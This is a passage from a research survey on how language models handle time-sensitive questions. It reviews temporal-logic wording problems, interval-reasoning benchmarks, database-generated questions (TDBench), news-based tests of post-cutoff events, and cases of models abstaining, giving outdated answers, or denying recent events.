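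Even people who know temporal logic misread these operators. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic. When they translated formulas into English, the students got 23% of the answers wrong in one round and 24% in another, and the researchers got 15% wrong. Two common mistakes were thinking that "x until y" is satisfied even if y never happens, and thinking that x has to stop when y starts. The second reading would make the Dickens example false in every year, since he lived well into the Victorian era.

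Everyday words seem to be part of the problem. The students' software used the word "after" for the "next" operator. In English, "after" joins two events ("lunch after the lecture"), and some students wrote formulas as if the operator did the same. The course later renamed it "next_state", which seems to have helped. The reverse task, translating English into formulas, was even harder. Greenman and colleagues meant "Blue will turn on" to include cases where the blue light is already on. Some students thought the light must first be off, which the researchers accepted as a reasonable reading.

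This matters for Drowzee because a program can evaluate a formula correctly while the English question has a different answer. In an example from *LTLBench*, event 3 happens first. Event 1 can follow event 3, event 3 can follow event 1, and event 2 can follow either. The final claim is that event 1 happening implies that event 2 will always happen eventually. By the rules of the logic, this is true. The formula applies to the first moment, when event 3 is happening and event 1 is not, and an implication with a false condition counts as true. A careful reader of the English would say the claim is false, because events 1 and 3 could alternate forever.

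The program that Tang and Belle print with this example also differs from the English. It lists the two possible successors of event 1 on separate lines, but NuSMV applies only the first matching line, so in the program event 2 always follows event 1. A model that reasons correctly from the English could therefore lose points on such questions.

None of this shows how many of Drowzee's hallucinations are due to wording. Claude 3.5 evidently understood the Ben 10 question, and there is some evidence that better wording does not always help. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received temporal rules in informal English, in precise English, or in precise English with the formula, and no version reliably improved accuracy. But even the informal version was ordinary English, such as "Whenever a triangle appears, a blue item should eventually appear too",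 unlike a question about whether an era will "globally happen".

### Reasoning about intervals without facts to recall

A wrong answer to one of Drowzee's temporal questions can come from a wrong date, a misreading or a failure to compare intervals. Recent tests measure how well models compare intervals by supplying all the necessary information in the prompt, and newer models are much better at it.

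Most of these tests use Allen's interval algebra, a system of 13 relations that covers every way two periods can be placed in time relative to each other. Dickens's life "overlaps" the Victorian era because it began before the era and ended during it. The period from 2001 to 2003 comes "before" the run of Ben 10. Combining two relations can give a third. If A comes after C, and B takes place during C, then A comes after B.

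*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tests 32 models on 1,806 questions about Allen's relations and eight similar systems, some for time and some for space. Nearly half the questions are about time. A typical question gives the relation between x and y and the relation between y and z, and asks for every possible relation between x and z. The model must name exactly that set. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of one of the models in Drowzee's experiments, got 6% right, and GPT-5.2, released about two years later, got 92%.

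Much of this improvement comes from reasoning before answering. GPT-5 got about 90% right and generated an average of 4,149 tokens per question, including its reasoning. GPT-5.1, a later model that adjusts how much it reasons, got 22% right and generated 24 tokens per question. Because Drowzee required models to give their verdict first, its results may reflect how well they answer quickly more than what they can work out.

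*QSTRBench* also allows a nearly direct comparison between reasoning about time and reasoning about space, because both sets of questions have the same form and scoring. Averaged over all the models, they did best on a system of three relations between points in time. They also did better on Allen's 13 relations than on two systems with 8 relations between regions in space, and better on a system of 25 relations between periods than on one with 22 relations between regions. This is evidence against the idea that time is unusually hard to reason about, but it is not conclusive, because time has only one dimension and regions in space have at least two, which probably makes regions harder for anyone.

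Several of Drowzee's developers have since built a test with adjustable difficulty. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, generate sets of events with letters for names, define Allen's relations in the prompt, and state some of the relations between the events. The model then has to say whether another relation follows. They calculate the difficulty of a set of n events as

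D = n^1.75 × w,

where w is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has the lowest weight, 0.8, while "overlaps" and "during" have the highest, 2.0. The exponent gives the simplest possible task, with three events and two stated relations, a difficulty of about 10. The hardest level, 185, has 16 events and about 60 stated relations.

The models also had to list their reasoning steps, which a program checked. The table shows average percentages over 1,200 questions at six levels of difficulty.

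| Model | Right answer, all steps valid | Right answer, at least one invalid step | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 13.9 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5 | 7.8 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8 | 12.2 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.8 | 19.9 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 26.0 | 71.4 |

Scores fell steadily as difficulty rose. GPT-5-mini answered 93.5% of the easiest questions and 72.5% of the hardest correctly with valid steps. The last column is probably the fairer measure of whether the strongest models can compare intervals, because the check of the steps is very strict. A step counts as valid only if it names exactly the relations that are still possible, so a true but less specific statement fails. But each derivable relation gives one question with the answer "yes" and twelve with "no", so a model that leans towards "no" will do well without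 much reasoning unless the sample is balanced.

DeepSeek-R1 also lost points because its reasoning exceeded the response length limit on 74 of the 200 hardest questions, a problem that has little to do with reasoning about time.

Drowzee's temporal questions are simpler than most of these, since they usually involve one or two periods and a window. Models that can keep track of 16 events should rarely fail to compare 2003 with 2005. If current models still get Drowzee's questions wrong, the likely causes are wrong dates and misread questions, but nobody seems to have run the temporal questions on these models to check.

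### A paired design

To measure what time contributes, a tester would have to ask questions in matched versions that differ in one respect only. For Ben 10, the versions could look like this:

| Version | Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formula wording | Would the original Ben 10 series finally happen between 1 and 3 years after 2000? | Interpret the operator, recall the dates, compare |
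| Plain wording | Did the original Ben 10 series air at any time from 2001 to 2003? | Recall the dates, compare |
| Dates supplied | A series aired from 2005 to 2008. Did it air at any time from 2001 to 2003? | Compare |
| No time | A chapter runs from page 2005 to page 2008. Is any of it on pages 2001 to 2003? | Compare the same numbers |

The right answer is "no" in every row. If a model does worse with the formula wording than with the plain wording, the odd English is the cause. If it does worse with the plain wording than with supplied dates, that suggests it has trouble recalling the dates. If it does worse on the series with supplied dates than on the chapter, it has more trouble comparing periods than comparing page numbers, which would be an effect of time on reasoning.

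Models might also remember dates less well than other numbers. Testing this requires questions about ranges that have nothing to do with time, such as latitudes. For example, "Does any part of Chile lie between 10 and 13 degrees south?" has the same form as the plain question about Ben 10, and answering it requires remembering Chile's range of latitudes, which begins at about 17 degrees south. The tester would pair time questions with latitude questions, matching them on how often their subjects appear on the web, the share of "yes" answers, and how far the window lies from the boundary relative to the length of the range. The matching would be imperfect, but it would remove the most obvious differences between Drowzee's two sets.

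Asking separately about the two ends of each range would show whether the model knows them. If the model no longer does worse on time among the pairs where it knows all the numbers, the problem is recall. The tester should also report the result for all pairs, because keeping only those with known numbers removes any effect of time on recall.

Pairs that a model gets both right or both wrong do not affect the estimate. Suppose that in n pairs the model fails only the temporal question b times and only the other question c times. The estimated effect of time on the error rate is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

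√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With 1,000 pairs, b = 120 and c = 80, time would add 4 percentage points to the error rate, give or take about 2.8. The calculation assumes that each pair uses different facts, so a tester who generates fifty nested questions from the dates of one television series should first average their results into one.

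## Temporal questions generated from dated database records

Drowzee's temporal questions start as logical formulas, which often sound odd in English. Databases are a more natural starting point because programmers can already query them about dates in a standard language, SQL. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDBench, which turns tables of dated facts into questions with known answers.

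### From a table row to a question

TDBench needs a table whose rows have a start date and an end date. One of its tables lists national leaders by country, role and name. If a leader is still in office, the end date is empty.

The program first chooses what to ask for by using a temporal functional dependency, a rule that some columns determine the value of another column at any given moment. For example, if two rows are valid at the same time and agree on country and role, they must also agree on the name. Brazil has had many presidents but only one at a time, so the program can give the country, the role and a time, and ask for the name. The rule fails for San Marino, which always has two heads of state, so a question about them would have two right answers.

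The program then adds a condition on time, using one of the 13 relations that Allen's interval algebra defines between two periods, a and b. In TDBench, a is the period in the record, such as a president's term, and the program picks b.

| Relation of a to b | Condition | Same relation seen from b |
|---|---|---|
| before | a ends before b starts | after |
| meets | a ends at the moment b starts | met by |
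| overlaps | a starts before b and ends during b | overlapped by |
| starts | a and b start together, and a ends first | started by |
| finishes | a and b end together, and a starts later | finished by |
| during | a starts after b and ends before b | contains |
| equals | a and b start and end together | equals |

If b runs from September 2000 to March 2001, Bill Clinton's presidency overlaps b, because it began in 1993 and ended in January 2001.

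One of the worked examples in the paper uses the record of Michel Temer, whose term as president of Brazil ended on 1 January 2019:

1. The program writes a basic query for the names and end dates of Brazil's presidents: SELECT name, end FROM Leader WHERE country = 'Brazil' AND role = 'President'.
2. It chooses the relation "meets" and a period b from 1 January to 1 May 2019. It then adds the condition that the end date must be four months before 1 May 2019.
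3. The database returns Temer's name and the date 1 January 2019.
4. GPT-4o translates the query into English in several ways, for instance by asking which president of Brazil finished his term four months before 1 May 2019.

A period picked at random would almost never begin on the day a president left office, so the program presumably bases some periods on dates in the records. When no record matches the period, the question has no valid answer.

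#### Joining two tables

TDBench can also combine tables with a temporal join, which pairs two rows if they agree on a shared column and their periods overlap. For example, the table of Olympic Games has a row for the 1956 Winter Games in Italy, and the table of leaders has Giovanni Gronchi as president of Italy from 1955 to 1962. The joined row produces the question of who was president of the host country during those Games. The question can omit the date, which the model then has to work out.

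Identifying the Games only by number ("the 7th Winter Olympics") adds another step to the question. GPT-4o named the right leader for 87% of the questions without this step and 90% of those with it. The accuracy of Granite 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 74% to 11%.

Supplying Wikipedia passages did not always help. It lowered GPT-4's score on the shorter questions from 67% to 35%, counting only responses with the right leader and dates. The search had often found passages about the wrong Games, such as those of 1964 for a question about the 7th Winter Olympics. Showing GPT-4 examples of step-by-step reasoning raised its score to 92%.

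### Updating the table and using other databases

When a president leaves office, someone enters the end date in the table and adds a row for the successor. The program then reruns its queries and updates the answer to who is currently president. As long as someone maintains the table, this prevents the outdated answer keys that Jiang and colleagues found in popular benchmarks. Contamination is still possible, because the question about Temer and its answer never change and can end up in training data. To address this, *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata from different dates and asks only about facts that are new or have changed.

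The method works with any suitable table. Kim and colleagues generated 6,177 questions from Wikipedia data on countries, athletes, organisations and the Olympics. They generated another 1,704 from specialist data on laws about same-sex couples, carbon taxes, UNESCO heritage and remade Netflix shows. Fewer web pages cover the specialist subjects, but the data came from public websites, so models may have trained on it.

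An organisation's private records are a safer source of unseen answers, but they can't test recall. No model can answer from memory which doctor treated a particular patient, so a closed-book question about it tests only whether the model abstains, while including the records in the prompt makes it a test of reading comprehension.

### Checking the dates as well as the answer

A model can name the right person for the wrong reason. TDBench therefore asks models to state the dates behind their answers, and it knows from the relation which dates matter. "Before" depends on the end date, "after" on the start date, and "contains" on both. The time accuracy of a response to question q is

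T(q) = (number of required dates that the response gives correctly) / (number of required dates).

Kim and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct responses to questions about the present, such as who is currently president of Italy. "With date" means both the answer and the date were right.

| Model | Wikipedia, answer | Wikipedia, with date | Laws, answer | Laws, with date |
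|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 48.8 | 84.3 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3 | 32.8 | 84.3 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6 | 56.7 | 84.6 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.7 | 34.1 | 84.0 | 34.2 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 26.1 | 90.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5 | 22.4 | 84.3 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44.5 | 29.6 | 82.4 | 52.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.9 | 30.9 | 74.1 | 42.2 |
| Average | 56.9 | 35.2 | 83.5 | 40.7 |

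On the Wikipedia questions, about 38% of the right answers lacked the right date. Kim and colleagues treat these as hallucinated dates, but the figure also includes responses that gave no date. The model that judged the dates was right in about 91% of the 130 cases the researchers checked. The share of right answers with a false date is therefore probably somewhat lower than 38%.

The date check is most useful for questions that are easy to guess. One question about laws was whether joint adoption by same-sex couples is legal or illegal in Argentina. Granite, the smallest open model, had the highest score on the law questions, but more than two thirds of its right answers came without the right date. The answer to each Netflix question was a director's name, which is much harder to guess, and average accuracy was 28.6%. Differences in accuracy between subjects may therefore depend as much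 on the form of the answer as on how often the facts appear on the web.

Not all of the wrong answers are inventions either, because the Wikipedia tables date from January 2025, after these models' training cutoffs. The instructions did allow the reply "unsure". *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts wrong answers by looking up each name in a table of past office-holders. If the person held the office at the model's training cutoff and has since left, the procedure counts the answer as outdated. It counts a name as invented only if it matches nobody who held the office.

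### Questions with no valid answer

Some queries return no results. For example, no US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001, so the correct answer is that there was no such president. Some models answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001. They may have matched the date in the question and ignored the half year.

The prompt contained the relevant table rows, some irrelevant ones, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if nothing fitted. GPT-4o gave that reply for 62.4% of these questions. No other model reached 50%, and Mixtral reached only 7.8%. Since the models had the facts they needed, these failures are strong evidence of faulty reasoning or a tendency to name somebody.

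Including the database rows raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Without the rows, GPT-4o's score fell to 37.4%, but Mixtral's rose to 28.9% and GPT-3.5's rose from 17.9% to 56.8%. Seeing a list of real presidents may make a weak model more likely to pick one.

A high score on questions with no valid answer can also be misleading. After GPT-3.5 was given examples of reasoning with timelines, it correctly handled 97.1% of these questions in the closed-book setting. But its score on questions with exactly one answer, with dates included in the scoring, fell from 38.7% to 12.7%. The examples seem to have led it to reply "No answer" to almost everything. A tester should always report the two scores together.

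"No answer" also means something different from "unsure". "No answer" is a claim that nobody fits the description, while "unsure" is an abstention. TDBench's instructions offer both, but *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a study of abstention in questions about time, treats "No Answer" as a way of abstaining. If a test doesn't separate them, a model that says nobody fits because it knows the full list of presidents gets the same credit as one that abstains because it knows nothing about them.

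### Which relations are hard

When given the table rows, models did best on "equals", while "contains" and "overlaps" were among the hardest relations. Stricter scoring may explain part of this gap, because "contains" and "overlaps" require two correct dates and "before" requires only one. But "equals" also requires two, so scoring can't explain the whole gap.

Newer models handle such relations better. *ChronoQG* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents another generator based on Allen's relations. When models answered some of its questions from supplied facts, GPT-4o got 75.4% of those comparing two periods right, and GPT-5 got 90.1%.

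### Translation errors

Kim and colleagues checked 130 of GPT-4o's translations of queries into questions and found that 91.5% matched the query. The most common error, such as changing "prime minister of Japan" to "Japanese prime minister", was harmless. Other errors can change the answer, as when "1 November" became "November". TDBench may then mark a correct answer to the mistranslated question as wrong, which looks like a hallucination. This matters most for strong models, because they make so few errors that a few bad questions could account for most of them.

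*Q-TIE* (2026), a study of searching by date, reproduces a TDBench question that asks which basketball team Kevin Durant was part of during the period from 2006 to 2007. The query requires that he joined in 2006 and left in 2007, which fits his one season at the University of Texas. But the question's wording also fits the Seattle SuperSonics, who drafted him in June 2007, so a model that answers Seattle would unfairly be marked wrong.

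Kim and colleagues illustrate "contains" with a question about which emperor of Japan began his reign before October 2019 and ended it after 26 August 2024. The printed answer, Akihito, is wrong, since the same example gives 1 May 2019 as the end of his reign. His successor, Naruhito, still reigns, so the question has no valid answer. The database could not have returned Akihito for this query, which suggests that the error was made while preparing the paper.

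ChronoQG checks for bad rewording by having a second model answer the reworded question from the supporting facts. If the answer differs from the database's, the program repairs or discards the question. The checking model was right on only 92% of reliable questions, so the check will reject some good questions, probably the harder ones. It may also accept a bad question whose answer happens to stay the same.

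Liu and colleagues also discard time conditions that don't affect the answer. In one example, 26 people in the database studied at the University of Calgary, and 4 of them also studied at the University of Alberta. Only one of the four started at Alberta while still studying at Calgary, so the question can't be answered without the time condition. TDBench doesn't check for this, so a model could sometimes answer its questions while ignoring the dates.

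### Famous facts and newer models

Kim and colleagues deliberately chose people and organisations that most models have probably read about. So although the answer to the question about Temer may be absent from the training text, it is easy to derive from a date given on many web pages. A wrong answer is therefore less likely to be due to ignorance, but a model can also answer correctly from memory when the test is supposed to measure reading.

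*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) measured this effect with a football database and a second version in which facts such as birth dates and home countries were altered. Models answered 214 matching questions with the tables in the prompt. On simple lookups, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well with both versions. With the altered version, its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower on questions that required linking tables, and 19 points lower on those that also required comparing or ordering records. The 19-point gap comes from only 74 questions, but it suggests that familiar facts still raise the scores of recent models when the reasoning is harder.

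The most extensive test of current models uses official records from Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) turns the government's conversion table into 7,995 questions, using fixed templates instead of a language model. This rules out translation errors but not other faults. In 779 questions, for example, a model could copy the new name of a ward (a local district) from the old address in the question.

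In a related set of short questions, Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if, when the question mentioned the reform, it gave the right new province at least half the time. At least 20 models passed. But when the question asked which province an old address was in without mentioning the reform, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Adding "as of" and a recent date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

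Using an old address in a question may prompt a model to give an outdated answer, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 then usually gave the new province first, which suggests that it had been responding to the wording. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so it seems to default to the old provinces.

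If a database-driven test asks about the present without giving a date, a model may therefore appear to lack a fact it can recall. Including a date can also cause errors. Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards whose province had kept its name, so the old answer was still right. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 more often placed these wards in a neighbouring province, and their accuracy fell by about 20 points.

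## Questions about events after the training cutoff

A tester can get a new question from a table of national leaders only after someone has added a row. News reports appear sooner and cover events that few databases record, such as a one-day fall in the price of gold. A tester who asks about events after the training cutoff also doesn't have to derive or invent the answers.

Besides the unreliability of published cutoffs, the main difficulty is that a question about a new event can have an old answer.

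### Refreshed question sets

RealTimeQA (Kasai et al., 2023) takes new questions every week from quizzes on news websites. Each release has only about ten questions, so a single answer can change a model's score by about ten percentage points. FreshQA (Vu et al., 2024) keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) object that these answers often change slowly and predictably, so strong models can get many of them right without looking anything up.

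Programs write the questions in newer test sets. *Daily Oracle*, by Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), turns daily news into questions, and *OKBench* (2025) is a fully automated benchmark that testers can generate on demand. *AntiLeak-Bench* builds its questions from changes in Wikidata, much as *LiveSearchBench* does.

Zhang and colleagues plan to replace the *LiveNewsBench* questions every quarter. They produce them in five steps:

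1. A program takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events, and GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query.
2. The program searches about 100 news outlets for articles from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it. GPT-4.1 removes irrelevant ones, which leaves about five per event.
3. GPT-5.1 drafts several questions from the articles and picks the best. The answer has to be short and unlikely to change, and finding it has to require more than one article.
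4. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles, and the program drops the question if the two answers differ. GPT-5.1 also checks the question against a reworded version of the rules.
5. For part of the set, a person accepts or rejects each question that is left.

The first release cost about $700 and has 340 test questions about events in November and December 2025. A human reviewer approved 200 of the questions. This reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check, and a second reviewer rejected 19% of a sample of 100. A fully automatic set may therefore have faults in roughly one in six questions, which is a lot for a test meant to measure a hallucination rate of 10%.

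One likely reason is that GPT-5.1 checks its own work, so a question is kept if the model misreads the articles the same way twice. Zhang and colleagues considered checking with a different model, but other models often failed to find the right answer and would have rejected the hardest questions.

These questions also stop being new as later models are released. The events came after the training cutoffs of the early 2026 models, but GPT-6 Astra has a later cutoff and its training data probably covers them. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) still recommends testing later models on the old questions, along with a new set about more recent events. The scores on the two sets should stay separate because the sets differ in topic and difficulty as well as date.

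### New questions with old answers

*FutureBench* has 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the stated cutoffs of the six models that Lai and Huang tested. Without any supporting text, the models still answered between 1.3% (DeepSeek-V3) and 10.0% (o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025) of the questions correctly.

Some of these questions come from recent news but ask about something older. One, from April 2026, asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Support ended in October 2025, on a date the company had announced years before. A third asks how long the Boko Haram insurgency in Borno State had lasted by April 2026. The answer is 17 years, which a model can work out if it has the 2009 start date.

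Pęzik and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing facts that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. A stricter rule of this kind makes the answers harder to guess, but it also limits the range of questions, since it favours deaths, accidents and exact figures.

#### The study of fact-checked claims

In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, Haorui He and colleagues measured how often old knowledge is enough to settle a new claim. They collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025, each with a published verdict from professional fact-checkers, and tested six models on them.

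One claim, from 22 November 2025, was that Barron Trump, a son of the US president, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. He was born on 20 March 2006, and the US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30, so he will be too young to serve until 2036. He could still announce a campaign for an office he is not allowed to hold, but that is so unlikely that a model can safely reject the claim without any news from 2025.

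Other claims needed no inference. One from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks to let a walrus sleep. Scarborough had done this in 2022, and the BBC reported it at the time.

To find such claims, the researchers had each model write a fact-checking article about every claim from memory. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the separate pieces of evidence from this article and from the one that the human fact-checkers had published. A program matched the two lists and calculated

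s = (1/|E|) × max Σ f(ẽ, e),

where E is the set of evidence in the human article, f is the similarity between a piece of the model's evidence ẽ and a piece of human evidence e, and the sum covers the best possible matching in which each piece appears at most once. Dividing by |E| lowers the score of a model that misses some of the evidence. They used three versions of f, one that compares wording and two that compare meaning. They flagged a claim as potentially answerable from older knowledge only if s reached a threshold on all three (0.25 for wording and 0.6 for meaning).

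Two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking judged 180 of the claims and agreed with each other on 97.8%. The two meaning-based measures matched their final judgement on 75.6% and 82.2% of these claims. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the best match on the same 180 claims, so agreement on other claims is probably a little lower. These figures describe each measure alone, but the results in the table depend on all three.

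The models then judged the claims with web search available. The table compares their macro-F1 on flagged claims and on the rest. F1 for one verdict, such as "refuted", combines the share of the model's "refuted" verdicts that are right with the share of refuted claims that it identifies. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all the verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, other claims | Difference |
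|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.09% | 57.68 | 52.81 | 4.87 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.09% | 61.22 | 49.88 | 11.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.31% | 54.79 | 52.57 | 2.22 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.86% | 61.07 | 52.50 | 8.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.97% | 56.41 | 46.82 | 9.59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.30% | 57.48 | 47.16 | 10.31 |

The largest difference between flagged and unflagged claims is 11.34 points, but old knowledge raises a model's score on the whole set by much less because most claims are unflagged. Qwen3.5 was 74.6% accurate on flagged claims and 63.7% accurate on the others. Including the flagged claims, which are 29.3% of the set, raises its overall accuracy by about 3 points. The same calculation gives between 1 and 2.4 points for the other models. These increases are still enough to change the order of models with similar scores. Gemini 3.0 Flash had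 the highest macro-F1 on the flagged claims, but GPT-5.2 had the highest on the rest.

Memory may not explain the whole gap either. A well-documented fact is easier both to remember and to find with a search engine. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro changed the direction of their searches less often on flagged claims, which fits both explanations.

GPT-4o-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, had a larger share of flagged claims than GPT-5.2, with a cutoff of August 2025. This is odd because a model with almost two more years of text should be able to settle more claims from memory. Most of the difference comes from the measure that compares wording, so it may reflect how the two models write more than what they know. The figures of 17% to 29% are therefore best read as rough evidence that the problem is common.

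### Four responses to an unseen event

Suppose a model's training text ends in early 2024, and a user asks it in January 2026 who won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. The winner was the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado. If the model does not give the right answer, it can respond in four ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstaining | "I don't know who won in 2025." |
| Giving an outdated answer | "The latest winner is Narges Mohammadi." (She won in 2023.) |
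| Inventing an answer | "Greta Thunberg won in 2025." |
| Denying the event | "Machado has not won the Nobel Peace Prize." |

Every answer except the abstention is a hallucination by the broader definition. By the standard of *HalluLens*, the outdated answer, like the one about Tokyo, is not a hallucination, but the denial is harder to classify. The training text doesn't mention a Nobel Prize for Machado, but text that ends in 2024 can't support any statement about 2025. A model that denies the prize because its training text doesn't mention it treats missing facts as false, as the 2025 version of Drowzee does with gaps in its database.

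A test set that uses only one form of question will miss some of these errors. "Who won in 2025?" can reveal an outdated or invented name, but it states no fact for the model to deny. "Why did Machado win?" states a fact the model might deny, but it supplies the name, so a tester can't see whether the model would have gotten it wrong.

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how often models abstain. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news of 17 and 18 November 2025, with "Not enough information to answer" as a fifth option. Five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 answered them without web search. The percentages in the table may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

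| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77 | 19 | 5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70 | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50 | 37 | 14 |
| Mistral Small | 43 | 39 | 18 |

When the models did choose an answer, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, whereas guessing would give 25%. Some questions contain strong hints. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Indian markets usually quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram, so gold is the obvious choice. On open questions, the models in *FutureBench* were right at most 10% of the time. The low rates of wrong answers in the table are therefore partly due to the format, which lets models abstain and makes answers easier to guess.

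Models did less well in *FutureBench*. Lai and Huang also gave their models a news-style passage on the right subject that did not contain the answer. The prompt told the models to reply "NOT_SUPPORTED" if neither the passage nor their own knowledge was enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for 80.9% of the questions about events after the cutoff, GPT-5.1 for 59.7%, o4-mini for 47.0% and GPT-4.1-mini for 27.0%. These models could answer at most 10% of the questions from memory, so most of their other answers were probably made up. A related passage seems to make models more willing to answer even when it doesn't help. However, Lai and Huang used a language model to write the passages and grade the responses, and no person checked the grades.

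The best recent evidence on outdated answers is the study of Vietnam's provinces, in which models that could recall the reform often still gave the old province. No published study seems to have measured all four responses in the leading models of late 2026.

### Denial of recent events

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), ChatGPT told users for most of the day that there had been no military invasion and that Maduro had not been arrested. When some users showed it screenshots of the news, it called them fakes or sensational rumours.

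This differs from an ordinary outdated answer because the users had supplied the right information and the assistant told them it was false. Someone unsure whether to believe the headlines would have come away more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Levante-EMV, a Spanish newspaper, suggests three causes. The model had no training data from after its cutoff, the free version may have skipped the web search to save time, and its developers may have told it to doubt sensitive political news. Only the first is certain. About 24 hours later, the assistants described the attack without disputing it. The more likely reason is a change in when they searched or in what they found, since developers can't retrain a large model in a day. The newspaper instead concluded that the models now had newer information. When Republic World (2026) asked Gemini, Perplexity and Grok on 5 January whether the capture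 was the start of a US takeover, all three discussed the capture as a real event.

A day later, Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why Machado had received the prize, which he had just read about in the *New York Times*. By his account, ChatGPT persisted in a demonstrably false claim about recent history. Levante-EMV gives GPT-5.2's training cutoff as June 2024, while Haorui He and colleagues give August 2025. The prize and the attack both came after these dates.

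These cases show that assistants used by the public sometimes deny real events, but not how often. People post striking failures online and rarely post correct answers. The cases also come from a single product over a few days.

A possible cause is that the model treats the end of its training data as the present, as van Adrichem and colleagues found for verb tenses. It would then treat any later date as the future and a report about it as fiction. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found replies that fit this explanation. With a search tool, Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained after 79 of its 124 apparent searches, and in 31 of these abstentions the reason it gave was that the date was in the future or fictional. They suspect that a fault in their own set-up may have kept the search results from reaching the final answer. Even so, the replies show how a multiple-choice test can hide denial. The model chose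 "Not enough information", which counts as an abstention, while its explanation treated the event as unreal.

To measure denial properly, a tester would need a control, because an assistant that accepts whatever the user mentions will never deny a real event but will also accept a fake one. The tester could ask about real recent events and plausible false ones in the same words, and report how often the assistant rejects each. The assistant should also be free to say that it can't confirm an event, which is the right response to both if it has no way to check.

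### The wildfire example

A tester can also put the new facts into the prompt. Li and colleagues did this in the 2025 Drowzee paper, in what they call a test of out-of-distribution knowledge. They wrote test cases about sporting events and natural disasters since June 2023, and illustrated the result with one conversation with GPT-3.5.

The first message to GPT-3.5 listed about ten disasters of 2023, most of them wildfires, with the country where each happened. The North Africa wildfires came first. Only one entry had a date, 7 June 2023, when smoke from Canadian fires turned the sky over New York orange. When asked next whether the North Africa wildfires had happened earliest, the model answered yes. Its stated reason was that the user had given the disasters in chronological order and these fires were first on the list.

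Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have assumed the list was in chronological order, or may have filled the gap with false knowledge from its training. The model's reply supports only the first explanation.

The answer is a hallucination because nothing in the prompt indicated that the list was chronological. It is harder to judge from the prompt alone whether the answer is also factually wrong, because the list gave no date for the North Africa fires. The best reply would have been that the list gave too little information. Li and colleagues, who had dates that GPT-3.5 was not given, count "yes" as wrong. They write that the fires they listed took place from July to December, which would put all of them after the orange sky in June.

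The example is therefore good evidence that the model failed to abstain, but weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar knowledge. GPT-3.5 might have made the same mistake with ten famous battles. To find out, a tester would give the model lists of old and new events, each in several random orders and with and without dates. If the model answers yes to the first event in both old and new lists, the cause is the order of the list. If it does so only for new events, unfamiliarity plays a part. The events are also unseen but not strictly out-of-distribution, since reports of wildfires are common in any large collection of web text. A single conversation with a model from the GPT-3.5 series can't show how often the mistake occurs, and it reveals little about current models.

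### What the questions measure when a model can search

Most assistants can now search the web, so they can answer a question about recent news without having been trained on it. The question now tests whether the model searches when it needs to, finds a suitable page and reads it correctly, and the model can fail at each step.

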